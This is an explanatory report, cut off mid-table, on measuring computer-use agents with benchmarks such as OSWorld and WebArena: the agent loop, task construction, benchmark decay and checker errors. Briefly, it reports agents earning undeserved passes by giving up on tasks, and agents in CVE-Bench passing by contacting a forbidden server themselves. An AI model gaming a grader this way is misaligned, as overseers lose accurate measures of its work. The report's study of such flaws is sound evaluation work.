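# Measuring how often computer-use agents complete tasks, and why completion rates can mislead

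## How a screen-operating agent works and what its completion rate counts

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates a computer through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and dragging. A user might ask one to rename a folder of photographs, or to copy figures from an email into a spreadsheet. The agent works through the programs' existing windows and menus, so the email program and the spreadsheet don't need a special connection to it.

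Researchers and AI companies compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of tasks with a rule for grading each one. Developers usually quote the completion rate, the share of the tasks that the agent finishes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced one widely used benchmark, OSWorld, in *OSWORLD* (2024). It runs on a real operating system with ordinary programs such as a web browser and an office suite. The best score on it has risen from about 12% to about 90% in a little over two years.

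### The loop

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot move a mouse by itself. A program called the harness does that, and the two take turns:

1. The harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model, along with the user's instruction and some record of the earlier turns.
2. The model returns an action as text, for example a right click at a point 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top.
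3. The harness carries out the action on the computer.
4. The harness captures the screen again, and the cycle repeats.

The loop ends when the model returns a signal that it has finished or that the task is impossible. It also ends when the agent uses up its step budget, the maximum number of turns the harness allows per task.

In the first OSWorld experiments, the model had a budget of 15 steps and received only its three most recent observations and actions. It wrote its actions in Python, using a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. It could also use three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last for tasks it judged impossible. Because an action is a piece of code, a single step can include several clicks.

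Xie and colleagues describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of modelling something that acts repeatedly without full information. The computer has a complete state, including every file, setting and open window, but the agent receives only an observation of it, usually the screenshot. Each action moves the computer to a new state, and at the end a reward function scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The difference between state and observation matters because a slide can look right on the screen while the file on the disk is still the old one, and the grade may depend on the file.

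In 2024 the weak point was the second step of the loop. Xie and colleagues looked at 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them. The plan in the model's comments would be sensible, but the click would land on the wrong thing. After a miss, the agent tended to click and miss again, or open a pop-up it could not get out of, until it ran out of steps.

### What the agent receives and what it can do

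In the simplest setup, the model receives only screenshots, so it has to find a button in the image and give the button's position in pixels.

Some harnesses also supply the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen made for screen readers and other assistive software. It lists buttons, menus and text fields with their names, positions and sizes, so the model can read coordinates instead of estimating them. Agents that work inside a web browser can get similar information from the page source, the code the browser uses to draw the page. In a hybrid method called Set-of-Marks, the harness draws numbered boxes around the elements in the screenshot, and the model chooses one by its number.

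Some programs support accessibility trees badly, and the trees are long. Xie and colleagues report that the raw version runs to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so they had to filter it heavily. Even after filtering, a single observation took up to about 6,000 tokens in nine cases out of ten.

The first OSWorld scores depended heavily on what the agent could observe. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also had the accessibility tree. Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision fell from 5.80% to 3.48% with the tree added. The best result in the paper, 12.24%, came from GPT-4 using the tree without screenshots. Most of today's leading entries use screenshots without the tree, so the best screenshot-only score, 5.80%, is probably a fairer baseline for them than the commonly quoted 12.24%.

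Agents also differ in how they can act. Many have only the mouse and keyboard. Others also have code tools, which let the model run terminal commands or write a short script, so it can change a spreadsheet without using the spreadsheet program.

Agents also differ in how many models they use. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, uses the term "agentic framework" on the official *OSWorld* page for a system that arranges one or more models into a workflow. Commonly, one model plans and another finds the place to click. The page lists these frameworks separately from general models, which can also hold a conversation or write code, and from specialized models, which their developers trained specifically for computer use.

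### What a task is, and how the rate adds tasks up

A benchmark task has a starting state, an instruction and a grading rule. The starting state is what is on the computer when the agent begins, such as which files exist and which windows are open. The instruction is what a user would type. The grading rule determines whether the attempt counts as a completion. In OSWorld, the rule is a program called a checker, which inspects files, settings or other traces on the machine after the agent stops.

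The completion rate is then a plain average:

```
completion rate = (r1 + r2 + ... + rN) / N × 100%

N  = number of tasks in the benchmark
ri = 1 if the grading rule passes the attempt at task i, otherwise 0
```

OSWorld is a slight exception, because a few of its checkers can give partial credit for a partly finished task. GPT-4's score of 12.24%, for example, works out to about 45.2 of 369 tasks. Partial credit has little effect on the total.

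Every task has the same weight in this average, however long it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two examples from OSWorld, where each task is worth about 0.3 percentage points. Filling the background layer of an image with green takes six actions, the median for the benchmark, while marking students' multiple-choice papers and entering the detailed scores in a spreadsheet takes 104.

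The average also includes 30 deliberately impossible tasks among OSWorld's 369. Most ask for a feature that the program lacks, and the agent passes by declaring FAIL. One of them asks for Chrome's menus in Korean. An agent that declared FAIL on every task would score 8.1%, higher than any of the screenshot-only agents that Xie and colleagues tested. They noticed that some agents, including Gemini-Pro working from screenshots, gave up easily and earned undeserved passes this way. The distortion matters much less at today's higher scores, but it is a reason to be careful with differences among the early results.

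### One task from setup to verdict

One of OSWorld's shorter tasks has the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free program similar to PowerPoint.

OSWorld runs each attempt in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, so nothing the agent does can damage the real computer. Before the agent starts, the harness restores the virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of the machine's entire state, then downloads the presentation into it and opens the file. Every agent therefore starts this task from the same screen.

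Suppose the presentation has six slides. A competent attempt might go like this:

1. The first screenshot shows the opening slides in a panel on the left. The model returns a scroll action, and the panel moves down to slides 5 and 6.
2. The model clicks slide 5.
3. It holds down Shift and clicks slide 6, which selects both.
4. It right-clicks the selection, and a menu opens.
5. It clicks the entry for duplicating slides. The next screenshot shows eight slides.
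6. It presses Ctrl+S to save.
7. It returns DONE.

That is seven turns, within the budget of 15. A person would need well under a minute. The agent can make a mistake on any turn. If the click in step 5 lands one line too low in the menu, a different command runs, and the agent has to notice this in the next screenshot and undo it.

OSWorld's harness then grades the task. It can first prepare the result, for example by bringing the right window to the front and saving the file. It copies the result out of the virtual machine, and the checker compares it with the target state, which is often a single reference file. The task adds 1 to the sum if the final presentation matches, and 0 if the agent duplicated only the last slide.

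The checker scores only the final state, so, as Epoch AI points out, an agent loses nothing by reaching it through unexpected actions. An agent that opens four wrong menus and backs out of each still scores 1, as does one that rewrites the file with a script, provided the result is right. The score can also depend on details the instruction leaves open. Duplicating the two slides one at a time would produce the order 5, 5, 6, 6, while the attempt above might produce 5, 6, 5, 6. A user might accept either, but whether both pass depends on what whoever wrote the checker thought of.

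### OSWorld's scores from 2024 to 2026

The full benchmark has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. They involve Chrome, the Thunderbird email program, the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP and a few other applications. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one application. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly because of network problems, so XLANG Lab lets testers leave them out. Most published scores are based on the remaining 361.

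The tasks are mostly short. The human testers, computer science students who had not used the software before, took a median of 112 seconds per task and completed 72.36% of the tasks. In the spring of 2024, GPT-4 completed 12.24%, about 60 percentage points less.

In July 2025 XLANG Lab repaired many faulty tasks, re-ran a range of models and called the result OSWorld-Verified. To appear on its leaderboard, developers let the lab run their agent or, if the lab trusts their institution, send it the trajectories, which are step-by-step records of each attempt. The later rows of the table below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the lab's workbook. Each shows the best result at the time for a single model without code tools or an accessibility tree. The January 2025 figure is from Steel.dev, a site that collects agent scores.

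| Date | Agent | Completion rate | Step budget | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 (accessibility tree only) | 12.24% | 15 | Original |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 32.6% | 50 | Original |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 50 | Verified |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 100 | Verified |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 100 | Verified |
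| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 100 | Verified |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | Verified |

The rise is too large to be an artefact, but the rows are not fully comparable because the tasks changed partway through the series and the step limit increased from 15 to 100.

Agentic frameworks passed the human testers' 72.36% somewhat earlier. The first entry in the workbook to do so was Agent S3, from the company Simular, which scored 72.6% in December 2025 by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. The highest entry as of August 2026 is another framework, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2%. It has code tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without them.

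Developers' own measurements are similar. Steel.dev lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, the latter averaged over five runs on Anthropic's own harness. R&D World (2026), in a comparison compiled from the companies' documents, lists 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The strongest models of late 2026 are missing from these lists, apparently because companies have moved on to a harder successor benchmark, OSWorld 2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives no OSWorld-Verified score, but reports OSWorld 2.1 scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Those are partial scores, which give credit for unfinished tasks, so they are not comparable with the completion rates in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement likewise gives a partial score on OSWorld 2.0 and none on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 also seem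 to have no public OSWorld-Verified score.

Completion rates are much lower on longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, has 108 tasks, and Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled human at roughly 1.6 hours per task. Leading models at first fully completed about 20% of them. By September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7%, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). In the same year, leading models scored above 80% on OSWorld-Verified and about 98% on one set of office tasks. These are all completion rates, for models at most a few months apart. Task length must account for a good part of the spread. The rest depends on details such as who wrote the tasks, which tools the agent had and what the grader accepted as done.

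## Building the test: environments, tasks and their upkeep

The first decision in building a benchmark for computer-use agents is where the agents will work. The usual options are a virtual machine, self-hosted copies of websites, and the live web. *WebForge* (2026) describes a trade-off between realism, reproducibility and scale, and concludes that no existing benchmark does well on all three. The choice also affects safety, because an agent that makes a mistake on a live website may send a real message or cancel a real booking.

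### Virtual machines

As in the slide example, OSWorld's harness restores a shared snapshot and adds the files and programs the task needs. Xie and colleagues chose this method because a separate snapshot for each task would take up gigabytes. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, with a document already open, because that is often when people want help.

*LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older office workflows on Windows, starts each run in a new virtual machine made from one fixed image. The harness keeps the agent's changes in a temporary layer, which it discards after grading.

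This setup is about as repeatable as a test on real software can be, and it uses the full versions of programs that people use. But OSWorld relies mainly on free Linux software, partly because open-source programs are easier to set up and inspect. Xie and colleagues also adapted 43 tasks for Windows, but testers have to activate the copyrighted software themselves. Epoch AI suspects that the Linux focus is not a big problem, since some evidence suggests that training on one operating system helps on another.

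A virtual machine can also lack hardware that a task depends on. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an OSWorld task about the battery percentage. No agent could complete it because the virtual machine had no battery.

The isolation protects the tester's own computer, but OSWorld's machines can still reach the internet. Tasks that use real websites therefore have the same problems as any other test on the live web.

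### Copied websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an early and influential set of website copies for *WebArena*. They reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and picked four common kinds of site: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system for running a shop. They built a working version of each from open-source software and filled it with data sampled from real sites. They added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and a copy of English Wikipedia. The sites run in containers, which are software packages that behave the same way on different machines, and a script resets them to a fixed starting state.

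On copies like these, an agent can log in, place orders and delete reviews without affecting anyone. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) points out that running agents on real services risks spamming, breaking the services' rules and changing data by accident.

Hosting the sites also gives the builders control over what happens during a task. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab combines desktop programs with 31 self-hosted services, including email, banking and team chat. Because the lab runs the email service, it can deliver a message mid-task that changes what the agent should do. That would be hard to arrange, and harder to repeat, with an outside email service.

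The main loss is variety, because fully copying a modern website takes so much work that these benchmarks cover few sites. *WebHarbor* (2026), a more recent set of rebuilt websites, notes that copies don't fully capture changing content, personalized pages, access restrictions or dependence on outside services. It warns that a strong result on the copies does not guarantee the same result, or safe behavior, on live sites.

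Developers can also easily tune an agent to a small, unchanging set of sites. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examines STeP, an agent that led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the best result in Zhou and colleagues' paper. Its developers had written fixed procedures for specific WebArena tasks, such as finding a user's profile on the forum. A redesign of the forum might break such a procedure, but WebArena's forum stays the same, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent could handle one.

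Even benchmarks that use copies of websites can lose a few tasks over time. *Web$hell* (2026), using a repaired version of WebArena, reports results on 789 of the benchmark's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia file needed for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded.

### The live web

Real websites give a test the most breadth. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Earlier researchers had used saved pages, on which an agent can only follow the path that someone recorded.

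Tests on live websites are harder to repeat because the sites change. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *WebForge* cites another group's finding that 12% of its sampled Mind2Web tasks had expired within a year. The 47% figure is higher partly because more time had passed, and it also seems to include tasks that an agent could still do by a new route.

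Results on the live web also depend on the tester's network, because a website may block some laboratories' computers but not others. *Back to Basics* (2026) ran an agent on WebVoyager, a set of 643 live-web tasks, then removed outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the network used for testing. This left 536 tasks and raised the agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2% with no change to the agent. On Online-Mind2Web, only 20 tasks were removed, and the score rose from 25.7% to 26.1%. The sorting was imperfect, since the grader had accepted the agent's work on 17 of the 107 tasks removed from WebVoyager.

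*WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent on 100 tasks on live websites, but 16 sites were unreachable from the team's network. In another 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or relied on a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. The categories overlap slightly, but these problems affected about twice as many tasks as the agent's own limitations did. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that websites' defenses against bots will become stricter, which would make testing on live sites harder.

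Dong and colleagues' audit allows a rough comparison of the three environments. They read 150 attempts that five benchmarks had graded as failures, looking for broken tasks. They found five among 23 failures on AssistantBench, which uses the open web, two among 57 on OSWorld, and none among 46 on WebArena and its visual counterpart, which use copied sites. The samples are small, but the order is as expected. Copies seem better for tracking progress over time, but live sites are still needed to check whether that progress carries over.

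### How OSWorld decayed

Before releasing OSWorld in April 2024, Xie and colleagues spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users reported about 300 faults in it. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repair, which took a team of about ten people roughly two months.

| Cause | Example | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
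| CAPTCHAs and other bot checks | Budget.com, a car rental site, began showing CAPTCHAs | Use a proxy server or switch to a similar site |
| Blocked addresses | NBA.com refused visitors from some regions | Use a proxy server |
| Redesigned sites | Apple changed the web addresses of its product comparison page | Update the checker or make it less strict |
| Expired dates | Booking tasks ran past their available dates | Extend the booking period from four months to at least eight |
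| Slow-loading programs | Setup commands ran before a document had opened | Make the setup wait |
| Missing valid answers | Two data files could be joined in several ways | Accept every valid result |

Slow loading can make a task fail before the agent has done anything. In one task, the user wants a screenshot copied to the current cursor position in a document. The setup program puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If the word processor is still loading, the key presses have no effect and the agent starts with the cursor in the wrong place. On the cloud machines the lab had moved to, LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time, so the team also had to shrink the machine images and speed up their storage.

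In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, often because the checker was looking for a page element that no longer existed. They estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. This is probably best read as an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46, so the agent would have had to pass every broken task to gain that much. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same 13 are worth about 3.5 points.

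XLANG Lab says that it mostly changed the checkers and reworded instructions only when it had to, to keep the tasks the same and new scores comparable with old ones. In one task, the user wants double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line that the instruction doesn't cover. More detailed wording would fix this but make the request easier and less natural. A checker that accepts the document whether or not the empty line is double-spaced leaves the agent's task unchanged.

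This preserves continuity only in part, because a more tolerant checker can raise the score of an agent that hasn't changed. Accounts of what the lab did also differ. Epoch AI says the July update changed most of the instructions as well as the checkers, and that the lab has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. Perhaps many of the edits were small, such as naming a file format, but easier or clearer tasks may still explain some of the rise in scores between 2024 and 2026.

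The lab also noticed that people who found faults in the benchmark had little reason to report them. Some fixed their own copies, and some altered tasks in ways that raised their scores. Two teams could then publish OSWorld results from different versions of the test, which was one reason for the verified leaderboard. The lab learned to rely less on outside websites as well, which led to the self-hosted services in OSWorld 2.0.

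### What Epoch AI found after the repair

Epoch AI reviewed all 361 commonly used OSWorld tasks when the best models were scoring almost 70%. One reviewer classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

Reviewers found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the reference answer to a calculation was wrong. Another mentioned an "IMDB Top 30 list" that they could not identify. In a third, a user complained that Chrome always opened an unwanted website and asked what to do. A written answer would have been reasonable, but the agent had to change the settings to pass. Some checkers were too strict or too lenient. One required noon as the pickup time for a rental car, although the user had given only the dates.

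Epoch AI considers this error rate normal for an AI benchmark. It mattered less when agents failed most of the tasks through their own mistakes. The best entry now scores 90.2%, so the share of tasks it fails is about the same as the share Epoch AI found faulty. These may not be the same tasks, because a lenient checker can also pass bad work, and the lab may have repaired some of the faulty tasks since. Still, a gap of two or three points between leading agents could easily come from faulty tasks.

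About another tenth of the tasks relied on live data from the internet. The most fragile example the reviewers gave was a task to find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor. Its checker looked for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a small redesign could make the task impossible to pass.

Ambiguity was harder to count. In one task, the user wants the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides: to the right on slide 3, to the center on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. On slide 4, two text boxes form a single group. An agent could reasonably do any of the following there:

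- center the text inside the top box;
- center the text inside both boxes;
- leave the text alone and move the top box to the center;
- move the whole group to the center.

The first option is the intended solution. One reviewer considered it the best guess, and the other thought the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous. An agent that chose the last option and carried it out perfectly would score 0, the same as an agent that couldn't find the slide.

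Epoch AI noticed that reviewers found an instruction less ambiguous when they knew more about the kind of work involved. To some extent, then, the task measures familiarity with office conventions, which is useful in an assistant but is a different skill from operating the program.

Epoch AI points out that human testers completed 72% of the original tasks, and suggests that ambiguity therefore affects at most 28%. The true share could be higher, because people can complete an ambiguous task by guessing correctly, and the 28% leaves those tasks out.

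### Deliberately impossible tasks

Users sometimes ask for things that their software can't do, and a good agent should tell them so. Xie and colleagues based OSWorld's impossible tasks on features that no longer existed or that users had only imagined. WebArena has similar tasks. In one, the user wants the phone number of a shop whose website doesn't give one. The agent should respond that no answer is available, and it fails if it invents a number.

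WebArena also shows how much a score can depend on an agent's readiness to give up. Zhou and colleagues at first told their agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that it could have attempted. The researchers removed the hint and ran it again:

| GPT-4 on WebArena | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Possible tasks | 8.63% | 13.02% |
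| Impossible tasks | 77.78% | 44.44% |
| All tasks | 11.70% | 14.41% |

The agent got worse at recognizing impossible tasks, but its overall score still rose by almost a quarter because few tasks were impossible. With more impossible tasks in the benchmark, the score could have fallen. It therefore helps to publish separate rates for possible and impossible tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did.

A benchmark can become nearly meaningless if many of its tasks are impossible. In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, 38% of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, beating an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OSWorld is less vulnerable to this problem because a much smaller share of its tasks are impossible.

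Tasks meant to be impossible also need upkeep, because agents find solutions that the builders missed. OSWorld's builders marked a request to customize the background of VS Code, a code editor, as impossible because the editor's own settings weren't enough, but some agents installed an extension that did the job. As part of its repairs, the lab added restrictions such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions. Other cases have no clear answer. If the user wants Bluetooth off and the computer has no working Bluetooth, the agent could reasonably report either that it succeeded or that the task is impossible.

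### From an idea to a usable task

Good tasks start from things people want to do. Xie and colleagues searched forums, tutorials, video tips and courses, judging demand by views and votes. They had to invent many of the tasks that involve several programs, because few examples were available online. They also took 84 tasks from other benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 templates with blanks and filled them in different ways to make 812 tasks. Templates save work, but tasks from the same template test similar skills, so the 812 tasks are less varied than 812 separately written ones would be.

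XLANG Lab tried four sources for the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. About 90% of the final set came from trained annotators, who learned each field from videos, documentation and practice with the software. Interviews with professionals produced good ideas but took too much time. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged the difficulty and rarely supplied missing details. A language model generated proposals quickly, but they had unrealistic files, combined unrelated steps and didn't account for other valid solutions.

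The builders then have to prepare each task's starting state and write its checker. In the original OSWorld, preparing the starting state took about one hour per task, and writing the checker took about two. The whole project took nine students about 1,800 hours, or almost five hours per task.

Next, people who didn't write the task attempt it. For OSWorld, two such people tried each task and reported unclear instructions, crashes and wrong grades. OSWorld 2.0 also uses two independent solvers per task, who check whether the instruction and files contain everything needed and whether the grading matches the intended result. The median task takes about 1.6 hours, so checking the full set this way probably takes several hundred hours.

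Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of WebArena tasks. About half of their failures came from misreading the request or giving incomplete answers. Several such failures on one task suggest that its wording needs work.

The builders then run several different agents on the tasks, which may reveal a valid solution that nobody expected or a way to earn credit without doing the work. In OSWorld 2.0, the trial runs come after a set of automatic tests written by a coding agent, and the team revises or removes tasks that remain unclear or infeasible.

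Zhu and colleagues recommend examining odd patterns in these runs. If strong agents keep failing an easy task, it may be broken, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. They found a bug this way in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark. Agents kept passing a test that required them to make a web application contact a forbidden server, because they could contact the server themselves.

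They also recommend an automatic solver, a program that completes the task correctly. If the checker rejects its result, the task or the checker is faulty. Very simple agents can reveal tasks that are too easy. Xue and colleagues built one that did little more than search Google and open a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on their own benchmark.

### Versions, replacements and retirement

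A score is hard to interpret unless you know which version of the test produced it. Dong and colleagues advise builders to version the tasks, environment and checkers together, since a change to any of them can change the result. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) sets a good example by identifying its test as the OSWorld 2.0 release of 24 June 2026, including its task definitions, files, machine image and copied websites. With these details, another team can later run the same test.

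Tasks on live websites go out of date as the sites change, and benchmark builders can only slow this. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks on live sites, uses relative dates instead of fixed ones, ranges instead of exact values, and several acceptable answers. Its developers still expect scores to drift. *WebFovea* suggests saving a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so that if an agent later gives a different answer, testers can check whether the website has changed.

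Benchmark developers also have to keep checking their tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) sets out a maintenance policy for the KNOWS benchmark. Its developers have listed 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose grading depends on website data. They commit to checking these by hand at regular intervals, publishing every change as a new version and archiving the old versions. An audit can also improve an older benchmark. For *WebArena Verified*, researchers reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks, repaired checkers and clarified instructions while keeping the original containers.

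When a task is beyond repair, the builders can replace or remove it. Xue and colleagues promise to replace such tasks with ones of similar difficulty, judged by the number of steps a person needs. This keeps the benchmark at 300 tasks, but step counts are a crude measure of difficulty. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) instead recommends formally removing the task and recalculating all earlier scores on the remaining ones. Removal gives cleaner comparisons if the results for individual tasks are still available, but over time it probably leaves a smaller test limited to the most stable websites. Doing neither is worse. Nobody maintained WebVoyager, so different testers dropped or simplified different tasks.

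### Building tests from screen recordings

All of these methods require either access to the software or a substitute written by hand. Both are difficult to get for hospital record systems, because the software is proprietary and contains patients' data. Recordings of people using such software are easier to get. *Screen2Bench* (2026), by Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues at Stanford University, uses these recordings to build tests automatically.

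Their system runs several AI agents inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool:

1. A program picks out the frames where the screen changes, groups them by type of screen and extracts the text.
2. Builder agents write a working imitation of the application. Separate critic agents compare it with the recording and list the differences for the builders to fix.
3. Other agents write tasks. Each has a goal, a checker and a "golden path", a sequence of actions that completes the task.
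4. The system resets the imitation, replays the golden path and confirms that the checker accepts the result.
5. It then tests wrong results, such as an untouched application, a mistyped value or a reversed decision. The checker has to reject them all.

The condition for steps 4 and 5 is simple to write down:

```
V(s) = f1(s) × f2(s) × ... × fn(s)

s     = final state of the application
fj(s) = 1 if the j-th check finds the expected value, otherwise 0

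V(s) must be 1 after the golden path
V(s) must be 0 after every wrong run
```

One failed check makes the product zero. An AI model has to grade free-text answers, such as a note in a patient's file, separately.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested the system on three simulated healthcare applications and compared it with Claude Code working alone from the same recordings. A task counted as working if it could be solved and its checker accepted correct runs and rejected a set of wrong ones. With Claude Opus 5.5, 37 of the system's 40 tasks worked when tested by an independent script, compared with 6 of 46 from Claude Code alone. The system's checkers verified every applicable value entered along the golden path, while those from Claude Code alone missed 18% to 37% of these values, depending on the application.

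The paper's main result is that the system won 71 of 72 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons reuse a small number of builds and Claude Opus 5.5 itself was the judge for two of the six measures. The count of working tasks is more convincing.

A recording also shows only what somebody did. If nobody opened a menu in the video, that menu may be empty in the imitation, and an agent that explores will run into dead ends that the real software doesn't have. Every build with the new system also stopped before confirming all of its own completion criteria. The original applications in the experiment were themselves simulations, and none of the measures compares an agent's completion rate in the imitation with its rate in the original. That comparison would be the most useful next step, since the imitation is meant to predict how an agent would do in software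 that researchers can't test directly.

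## Grading with a program that inspects the result

Checkers can inspect files and settings, as OSWorld's do. They can also inspect a web page's address or a database record. They usually need no person or AI model, so they are cheap and consistent. But a checker's author has to decide in advance what a correct result looks like, without knowing every way an agent might reach one.

### What a checker does

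In the slide example, OSWorld's checker compared the finished presentation with a target state. Other tasks need other evidence, and Xie and colleagues wrote 134 comparison functions for the benchmark. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the harness fetches Chrome's cookie data and a function checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. Some evidence is hard to extract, such as the account information that Thunderbird encrypts. When the correct answer changes over time, as a paper's citation count does, a script looks up the current value during grading.

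Web benchmarks often have to grade a written answer as well. WebArena uses several kinds of check, which *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark with the same rules, defines as follows:

| Check | The attempt passes if |
|---|---|
| Exact match | the answer is identical to the reference |
| Must include | the reference appears anywhere in the answer |
| Fuzzy match | a language model considers the answer equivalent to the reference |
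| Page address | the agent finishes on the expected page |
| Page state | certain elements of the page show the expected change |

Exact match can reject a correct answer because of a few extra words, while "must include" can accept the right name in a list of wrong ones. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent for web, desktop and mobile tasks, counts 176 "must include" tasks and 45 exact-match tasks in WebArena. The repaired version, *WebArena Verified*, requires answers in a fixed format instead of searching for matching text. For tasks that change something, it checks the data behind the website.

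Programs still do most of the grading on newer benchmarks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges account for 11.53% of the total score.

### Checkers that are too lax or too strict

Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which a user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit." The spreadsheet opens at 260%, and the checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down. An agent that zoomed out to an unreadable 10% would get a false pass, meaning that its attempt would be graded as a success although it didn't do the task.

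The car-rental checker from the previous section has the opposite fault. Because it requires the time to be noon, it gives a false fail to an agent that finds the right cars for the right dates but leaves another time selected.

Strict checkers often come from builders who had one solution in mind. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, give three examples from OSWorld-Verified:

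- An agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the checker's list had only variants such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg".
- A user wanted a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent used column D, and the checker looked only at column C.
- An agent switched Chrome to Korean with terminal commands, and the checker failed it. This was one of OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks, so the checker was probably still expecting the agent to declare FAIL.

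The second example is debatable, since most people would expect the new column to be next to the old ones. Reviewers can disagree about such cases, which makes a checker's error rate hard to measure.

### An audit of 150 failures

Dong and colleagues (July 2026) made the most direct attempt to measure false fails. In the review of 150 failure verdicts that the previous section used to count broken tasks, they also checked whether the agent had really failed. Of the 150 attempts, 57 came from three published OSWorld-Verified runs, and 93 came from a collection of web agents' trajectories that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues published in *AgentRewardBench* (2025).

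Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every trajectory, including the screenshots. They disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure on 74 of them. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 and a sample of 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided the label. The remaining 46 trajectories kept the label both models had chosen.

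| Benchmark | Wrong verdicts | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Agent really failed | Failures reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 | 57 |
| WebArena | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 23 |
| VisualWebArena | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 23 |
| WorkArena | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| AssistantBench | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 23 |
| All | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 | 150 |

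Overall, 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. The same method gives an interval of about 10% to 29% for OSWorld and 0% to 14% for WorkArena, where none of the failure verdicts were wrong.

The errors differ between benchmarks. WebArena's false fails came from matching text. In one case, it failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts among the top ten that recommended a single book. OSWorld's false fails came from valid solutions that its checkers weren't written to accept. WorkArena's tasks take place on ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, and its checkers look at specific fields in specific records, which probably leaves less room for an unexpected but correct result.

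How far can these labels be trusted? Dong and colleagues report both raw agreement and kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, so that 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Comparison | Trajectories | Raw agreement | Kappa |
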